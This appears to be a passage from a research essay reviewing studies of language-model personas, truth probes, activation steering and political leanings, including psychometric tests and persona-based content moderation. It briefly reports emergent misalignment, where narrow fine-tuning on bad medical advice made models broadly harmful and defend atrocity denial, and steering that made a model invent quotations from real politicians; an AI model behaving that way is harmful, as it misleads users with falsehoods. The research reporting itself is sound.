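*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applies truth probes and both behavioural tests to models playing people from the past. Its 15 main personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Historical personas are useful because people in the past sincerely believed things now known to be false.

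For each persona, the team generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Because both sets are false, a general tendency to rate falsehoods more highly can't explain the result if a role raises the probe's scores for only the first set.

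The team gave the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, its characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming them.
- Ordinary fine-tuning adjusted the model's weights using 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers in that character to its own, and then on the character's descriptions of itself.

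For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow (here, bad medical advice) makes a model harmful in many unrelated ways.

With a system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character in every test. It did so 98.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50.4% of the time with in-context examples, even with all 32. So if the probe detects little change under a system prompt, that isn't because the model failed to take up the role.

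In the challenge test, the researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the model's side of the conversation, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first stood by the claim. In the generalization test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether it used the claim in its reasoning.

### What the role changed

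The table gives the results for the three kinds of training on Llama. The first column is the rise in calibrated score, where a rise of 1 would move a statement from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one.

| | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
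| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model given ordinary fine-tuning almost always spoke as Darwin, but it gave up his mistaken beliefs about six times in seven when someone questioned them. Prompted characters defended such beliefs even less often. When challenged on true statements that their characters would have accepted, the fine-tuned models defended them 64.9% of the time, so they weren't simply giving way to any challenge. They often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

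Darwin's prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and the real Darwin might have reconsidered on hearing that many experts disagreed. But a modest character should also waver about true claims, and these models wavered much less about those.

The roles did have some effect inside the model. A system prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for both sets of false statements, but for all 15 personas it lowered them less for the statements the character would have believed. Those statements still stayed close to the other falsehoods and far from the truths. The team also trained a second probe to separate what a character would believe from what the character would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). The model seems to represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true, as role-play would require.

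Open Character Training made the model defend the character's false beliefs more than four times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did, and the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The 0.12 in the table needs some caution because it matches a reading from layer 30, and the team found that the original probe did no better than chance around that layer when the text was in chat format. The results at layer 56, where the probe worked well, support the same conclusion. There, the character's beliefs gained 0.20 relative to the other falsehoods after Open Character Training, while ordinary fine-tuning showed no gain (−0.03).

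In the misaligned models, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them moved furthest towards "true". Those models also, unusually, defended harmful falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% to 35% on Llama). Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while the training that misaligned these models changes their view of the world. The gap remained when character training used the same amount of data.

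That comparison is imperfect because the personas and the misaligned models had to defend different statements, and because the 0.28 covers only the kinds of statements that moved most. Neutral statements barely moved. In the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the three kinds of training ranked in the same order on the probe (0.04, 0.09 and 0.15), but character training and emergent misalignment were nearly equal on defending claims, at 42% and 43%.

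### From Darwin to a conservative

A conservative persona created by a prompt most closely resembles the system-prompt condition, in which what the model said changed completely but its representation of the truth hardly changed. This is only indirect evidence for role adoption, because only Nixon belonged to a modern political party and the statements were about facts.

Truth probes are hard to apply to most political and moral questions. To train one, researchers need statements they can label true or false, and there is no agreed label for "a car should spare the executive before the homeless person". A probe trained on geography would still produce a score for that sentence, but it isn't clear what the score would mean. Some of the statements in the misalignment tests have this problem too. Praise for a dictator is partly a value judgment, so a higher score might reflect something closer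 to approval than belief.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that, even with factual statements, a probe may be measuring how plausible a sentence sounds or how likely it is to appear in print. Their results give some support to this concern. After ordinary fine-tuning on Llama, the characters' false beliefs had a calibrated score of 0.43, but the training had added only 0.05. So they scored about 0.38 before the model had any role to play, well above the 0 of a typical falsehood. Claims about the aether, for example, sound like science, and many old books assert them. Subtracting the starting score removes much of this problem from the measured changes, but not all of it, because a role could also change how plausible a sentence seems.

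The probe scores partly matched Llama's behaviour. Llama defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the probe score explains about 4% of the variation in which claims the model defended. This suggests that the two tests have something in common, but the relationship is too weak to use one in place of the other.

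The challenge test also needs changes. "Many experts disagree" is a good reason to doubt a claim about light but a weak reason to abandon a view about abortion, and a conservative character might distrust experts anyway. The nearest political equivalent so far is the experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which users moved a persona's comments by about the same amount whatever the persona's politics. It tested pressure from a user's identity and opinions, but the persona did not first commit to a claim.

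Questions like those in the payment experiments are political and have correct answers, so they would avoid the problem of labels. A researcher could ask a Republican and a Democratic persona whether unemployment fell under Reagan while reading a truth probe. If the personas gave different answers but the probe gave the same score for both, the model would be behaving much like the Trump voters with the photographs.

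### Partisanship inside a model

Researchers have also looked for partisanship in a model's activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance. The probe at layer 18 scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

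When asked directly, the same model named the correct party for only 64.4% of tweets. The two percentages measure different things, and many tweets have no political content. Still, Tam takes the difference as a sign that the model represents more about partisanship than its answers show.

Tam then steered the model by pushing its activations along the partisan direction while it wrote. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model praised fairer health care when pushed to the left and continued with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. Steering changed its advice on where to live, from cities such as Portland and Austin to cities such as Tulsa and Oklahoma City, but had no clear effect on its advice about cars. Steering also made the model invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians.

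Some of the published examples are less clear. When Tam pushed the model left on adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea with more support among Democrats, it invented a warning from Obama against it. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model described Medicare for All in conservative terms and Obamacare's repeal in liberal ones. Tam tested 150 openings but presents the results mainly through examples, so it is hard to judge how often steering reversed the model's position.

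A second study gives firmer evidence that steering shifts answers consistently. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the same model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and the best probe reached 90% accuracy. Steering the 256 most responsive heads, a quarter of the total, moved the model's position on a political questionnaire in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions found in English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

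The experiments show that the model has a usable representation of how partisans write. This is narrower than Tam's claim that partisan bias is "a structural property" of how models encode information about their users. The model would need such a representation to predict the next word of a senator's tweet, guess a user's politics or play a conservative, whether or not it leaned either way itself. Part of the direction reflects subject matter. One of its strongest components responded to Republican tweets about tax collectors, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights.

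The partisan direction may therefore be the political counterpart of the one that tracked what Darwin would believe. If it is also at right angles to the truth direction, the model can represent what a Republican would say without treating it as true. A truth probe measures only one direction among thousands, so a persona could still change other parts of the model a great deal. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) argues that adopting a viewpoint reorganizes a model's representations.

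### If the assistant is a role too

All these tests compare what a model does in a role with what it does out of one, and some researchers doubt that a model is ever out of a role. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that everything a chatbot does is best understood as role-play. Marks and others developed this idea in 2026 into the "persona selection model". A language model first learns by predicting text written by many different people, which trains it to play whoever is writing. On this account, it continues to play whichever character best fits the context, and the helpful assistant that answers when there is no persona prompt is another of those characters.

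If that is right, asking a model to drop the conservative persona only moves it from one character to another. The assistant's answer is then no better evidence of what the model really thinks, and comparing the two answers only compares two roles. This objection is serious for political questions because developers train the assistant to be even-handed and inoffensive, so its opinion on abortion may be as much a performance as the conservative's.

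The reply is that some roles go deeper than others, and that researchers can measure how deep without finding a belief that belongs to no role. The philosopher David Chalmers draws a similar line between acting a character and becoming one. In the experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, prompting a model to be Darwin did not make the truth probe rate modern discoveries as less true, even those Darwin would have rejected. Open Character Training lowered those ratings on Llama, at least on a probe retrained for the new model. This difference between prompting and training would be real even if the modern view itself belonged only to the assistant role.

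The truth probe also depends less on the assistant than it might seem. The researchers trained it on plain statements, without the chat format that brings out the assistant, and labeled them using the facts rather than the model's answers. Almost every character a model can play agrees that Paris is in France, so factual knowledge gives the different roles a common standard. They don't share one on welfare or abortion, so the depth of a political role has to be judged by how long it lasts and how widely it affects the model's answers when nothing in the prompt elicits it.

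## Answers without a persona and behaviour outside the questionnaire

If a model has a political ideology of its own, the ideology should show when the prompt gives the model no character to play, and it should affect how the model handles ordinary tasks. Most models lean somewhat to the left by default, although the size of the lean depends a lot on how researchers measure it. The evidence on behaviour gives less support to the idea of a lasting ideology, because models' scores on psychological tests have predicted their behaviour poorly.

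### Answers with no persona

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes.

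On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, which is roughly the liberal pattern. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, though all 21 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues instead found high scores on all five foundations, possibly because their models tended to agree with any statement. The scenes avoid that problem because the model rates how wrong an act is, so they are probably the better measure.

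The largest gap was on loyalty, and it may not be political. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. Because the comparison is with the average American, it also can't show whether the models judge like typical liberals or go further than they do.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, measured the default leaning through stories. They took eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras to stop muggings. In each of four stages, the model described its thoughts and feelings and decided what to do. Three judge models then scored the replies on ten traits, which combine into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, Grok 4.1, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. (Another table in the same paper gives −18 for Grok and 14 to 28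 for the others.)

The scale makes models look more left-wing than they are. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored +15.5. One likely reason is that the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. Suppose an answer gets the neutral score of 10 out of 20 on the other eight traits, 18 on nuanced pragmatism and 4 on moral certainty. With the published weights, its total is

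0.875 × (18 − 10) − 1 × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13

So an answer could score 13 points to the left just because it acknowledges both sides. Subtracting 15.5 from the seven models' average of 30 leaves about half of their lean. The other table's figures give an average of 22, and the same subtraction leaves less than a third.

The models also didn't take the left-wing side on every issue. All eight were against teaching gender theory in elementary schools, although GPT's answers were mixed, and all eight would let speakers with extreme views give a talk. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's own tendencies from those of the parent or resident it plays in the story.

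Ordinary users also notice a lean. Khetan and Khetan cite a 2025 study by Sean Westwood and others that surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found a left-leaning slant in nearly all 24 models.

### What developers measure

Developers mostly test whether a model treats both sides alike, rather than its political position. In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored the answers for faults such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any political bias. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

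Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an argument that the Democrats' approach to health care is better, and the other for the same argument about the Republicans' approach. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

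These scores are compatible with the left-leaning answers in other studies, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when made to choose a side. We would expect a skilled role-player to write equally well for either side. High scores show that any default leaning has little effect on this kind of task, at least according to a judge made by one of the companies under test. They also show that developers can train for balance, so the answers a model gives without a persona partly reflect its developer's deliberate policy.

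### How far a label moves a model

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured how far models move from their usual answers in each political direction. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10.

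Seven open models took the test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. Most results were in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The team then repeated the test with the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" added to every character. The table shows the average shift, where negative numbers mean a move toward the left or toward libertarianism.

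| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | −1.25 | 1.42 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | 4.52 | 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.83 | −0.40 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.12 | −1.09 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | 4.67 | 7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | 5.20 | 6.87 |
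| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | 5.55 | 6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved the three large models three to four times as far as the left-libertarian one. On each axis, the models started only 15% to 25% of the way from the left-libertarian characters to the right-authoritarian ones, so they had less far to move toward the left. The smaller shift therefore doesn't mean that they resisted the left-wing role.

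That starting point is the average over all the unlabelled characters, which may differ from the model's answer with no character. The labels aren't quite symmetrical either. Few people would call themselves authoritarian, so the word may suggest a more extreme character than "libertarian" does. Three of the four small models moved to the economic right when the label was "left-libertarian", possibly because Americans associate libertarians with free markets.

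Rewording the prompt moved the large models' average position by only 0.3 to 0.9 points, so wording can't explain the labels' effect there. But in Mistral 7B, rewording moved it by about 1.6 points, slightly more than the left-libertarian label did. A small check with GPT-5.1 and 100 characters showed the same larger movement to the right.

The large models could clearly play right-wing characters despite their default leaning. It is harder to tell whether the leaning held them back a little, because the study has no answers from real right-wing authoritarians against which to judge how far the models should have moved.

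### From moral values to political positions

A prompt can also move a model across the political compass without using a political label. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral outlook and then the same political test. In the main version, the prompt contained a completed moral questionnaire whose answers endorsed or rejected a value such as loyalty, and it told the model that these answers described its own outlook.

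Two of the values were ethical theories: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The team also tested people on these two. It recruited 100 native English speakers from Britain and the United States, divided them by how they judged the moral dilemmas, and kept 30 in each group. The table shows how much further right or more authoritarian the endorsers were than the rejecters.

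| Value | Models, economic | Models, social | People, economic | People, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | – | – |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | – | – |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | – | – |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | – | – |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | – | – |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 1.86 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | −1.34 | −1.52 |

People and models differed in the same direction on both theories. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reflect patterns in human reasoning, but the evidence is weak. If people's positions had a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the standard error of each human difference would be about 0.8, as large as the economic difference for utilitarianism. There was also no human comparison for the five moral foundations, most of which moved the models much further.

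The models also had a more extreme task than the people. A model in the "reject care" condition disagreed with every statement about compassion, which hardly anyone would do. Much of the 5.76-point economic gap for care may come from scores shifting right in that condition, rather than shifting left in the condition that endorsed care.

Yuan and colleagues also described the moral outlook as someone else's and asked the models to predict that person's answers. If the models had firm politics of their own rather than playing a role, their answers should have shifted much less when they answered for themselves. Averaged over the seven values, the shift was 6.1 points when they answered for themselves and 6.7 when they predicted another person's answers. The small difference might be a trace of the default leaning, but the models mostly responded to an outlook in the same way whether it was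 described as theirs or someone else's. The shift grew to 8.5 points when they had to choose the answers most likely to win the other person's vote.

### Whether morality comes before politics in people

Yuan and colleagues start from the idea that political ideology grows out of moral intuitions, which political scientists have challenged even for people. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested it in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017) by measuring the same people's moral foundations more than once. Individuals' scores varied substantially over time, and those changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes.

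In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith used two panel studies and a nationally representative survey, and found consistent evidence that people's ideology predicts their moral intuitions. People may therefore adjust their moral answers to suit their politics, much as many adjust their opinions to suit their party.

Measurement error could explain part of both results, because noisy moral scores would look changeable and predict poorly even if nobody's morals had changed. Ideology could then appear to come first just because the survey measured it better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a person's moral scores are fixed and that only their politics change.

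Inferring that moral views underlie politics would be even less wise with a model than with people, because a prompt can supply either one. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues supplied a political label and changed the moral answers, while Yuan and colleagues supplied moral answers and changed the politics. We would expect both results if the model has learned that the two go together in people. So conservative moral answers from a conservative persona aren't evidence that its politics have a deeper basis.

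### Testing the tests

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One check is convergent validity, which means that scores on related tests correlate as theory predicts. For example, people who score high on sexism also tend to score high on racism. Another is ecological validity, which means that scores predict behaviour in realistic situations, such as how someone treats female job applicants. A test can have convergent validity without ecological validity if people give the same sort of answer on every questionnaire but act differently elsewhere.

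In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran both checks on 17 models without personas. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and standard tests of sexism and racism. Each model took every test five times.

The team first tested reliability by checking how often a model chose the same answer after a change to the question. In one version, they reworded every item while keeping its meaning, and in another, they reversed the order of the answer options. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models, with the lowest and highest models' shares in brackets.

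| | Sexism test | Racism test | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% (41–74%) | 62% (33–88%) | 63% (41–85%) |
| Reversed options | 65% (19–91%) | 62% (0–90%) | 58% (40–72%) |

The two rows look alike, but Jung and colleagues interpret them differently. Rewording also changes people's answers, and when the team gave both wordings to 144 Americans, the amount of change in most models was within the human range. Reversing the options shouldn't change the meaning, and earlier research found that it makes little difference to people's answers. Some of the models' changes were random, since even replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt changed up to about a quarter of most models' answers. Reversing the options usually changed more, and on the moral questionnaire it changed 28% of even the steadiest model's answers.

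Costa and colleagues, who repeated identical prompts, could not have detected this kind of inconsistency.

The tests then seemed to pass the convergent check, but the evidence is weak. Across the 17 models, the correlation was 0.47 between sexism and racism scores, 0.43 between respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism (the view that women are pure and need protecting), and −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism. All three have the sign that theory predicts, but with so few models, the 95% range for each includes zero. The range for the first, for instance, runs from about 0 to 0.8. Several of the models also come from the same families, which weakens the evidence further.

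### Scores against behaviour

For the ecological check, Jung and colleagues gave the models three realistic tasks:

- **Reference letters.** The models wrote letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. The team counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "brilliant" for men.
- **Housing advice.** Black and white users moving to one of ten American cities asked for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The team measured whether white users got suggestions in better-off areas.
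- **Moral advice.** The models advised people on 227 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event when the boss had deliberately left them out. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral value at stake.

If the tests predicted behaviour, models that scored higher for sexism would have written more stereotyped letters, and the other two subjects would have shown similar patterns. But the correlations were negative for sexism and racism, and only weakly positive for the third subject. Models that scored as less sexist or racist therefore tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with phrases about warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but give more unequal housing advice.

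One possible explanation is safety training. Developers have trained models to reject obviously sensitive statements such as "Women are too easily offended," but a request for a reference letter has no such obvious cue. The test may therefore measure how well a model recognizes a sensitive question.

The behavioural measures also have faults. The word list for the letters counts "her" and "him" as signs of a warm, caring description but leaves out "his", so "her work" adds to a woman's total but "his work" doesn't add to a man's. This inflates the stereotyping score for any model and adds noise to the ranking, because some models use more pronouns than others. Each subject also had only one task, and a different task might have given a different ranking.

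Random noise would only pull a correlation towards zero, though, so it can't easily explain a strong negative one. And a test that fails to predict behaviour is weak evidence of a stable disposition, even if the task is partly at fault. Jung and colleagues didn't test political leaning, and political questionnaires might predict behaviour better. But other researchers use the same moral questionnaire to compare conservative and progressive personas, and they can't assume that its scores predict how a persona behaves.

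### Political personas at work

Research on content moderation gives more support to the expectation that politics shows in behaviour. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 characters. For each model, they picked 400 characters with extreme results and had the model decide, as each character, whether posts or memes were hateful.

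Personas barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B correctly classified 80.8% of 10,000 posts about groups such as Muslims or women without a persona, and 81.3% with one. One small image model was an exception, and its accuracy on memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. Personas with similar accuracy can still differ in how readily they flag posts. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of posts as hateful with a left-libertarian persona and 31.5% with a right-authoritarian one. The left-libertarian personas caught more of the hate but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy was nearly the same.

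The political differences were clearer on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so a perfect moderator would flag every one. The table shows the share of these posts that left-wing and right-wing characters flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 70B, left | Llama 3.1 70B, right | Qwen2.5 32B, left | Qwen2.5 32B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
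| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 37.3% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 43.4% | 50.9% |

In both of these models, the characters on each side were more likely to flag attacks on their own side. A general left-wing bias can't produce this pattern, because the right-wing characters were stricter than the left-wing ones about attacks on the right. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not show the pattern, and its left-wing characters flagged more content regardless of the target.

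Questionnaire answers therefore predicted behaviour here, whereas in the study by Jung and colleagues they did not. Jung and colleagues compared 17 models with one another. Civelli and colleagues compared characters played by the same model, and the prompt included the character's description in both the questionnaire and the moderation task. A description of a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism, for example, can affect both sets of answers. The questionnaire answers can so predict what the model does under the same description, even if they don't reflect a lasting disposition in the model.

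The persona still affected more than the model's questionnaire answers. It also led the model to favour the persona's side in a practical task, which meets the behavioural part of the standard for commitment. But this effect lasts only while the description is in the prompt, which role adoption also predicts.

### Default leanings under pressure

A default leaning meets one condition for commitment, since it is there when nobody has supplied a label. Persona experiments are a poor way to test whether it also resists pressure, because a model with left-leaning answers that plays a convincing authoritarian is following an instruction. A liberal actor could play the same role without giving up any liberal beliefs. The large shifts that Bernardelle and colleagues found therefore show that the leaning doesn't prevent role-play, but they can't show that it is weakly held.

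The scenarios in Khetan and Khetan's study come closer, because they raise the stakes without asking the model to adopt different politics. In the third stage, a deadline approaches and the model has to say what is non-negotiable. The judges gave each reply a "commitment" score from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance and a promise to act). It averaged 3.08 when the models answered a plain political question and 4.47 during the scenarios. Yet no model's political position shifted by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale between the first stage and the last.

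That score measures how decisively a model takes a side when a scenario calls for one. The scenarios don't consistently press the model to change sides. The model's earlier replies are also part of the conversation, so its later replies may simply be consistent with them. A person who has just told a neighbour that the cameras must go will probably say something similar five minutes later, whether or not they hold the view deeply.

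The experiments on political sycophancy by Fu and colleagues did push in a definite political direction, by describing the user as left-wing or right-wing. Kimi K2.5, given no persona, wrote very different comments for the two kinds of user. Some of that difference may be tact, but if a description of the reader can change the model's answers this much, its own political leaning is at most a starting point for them.
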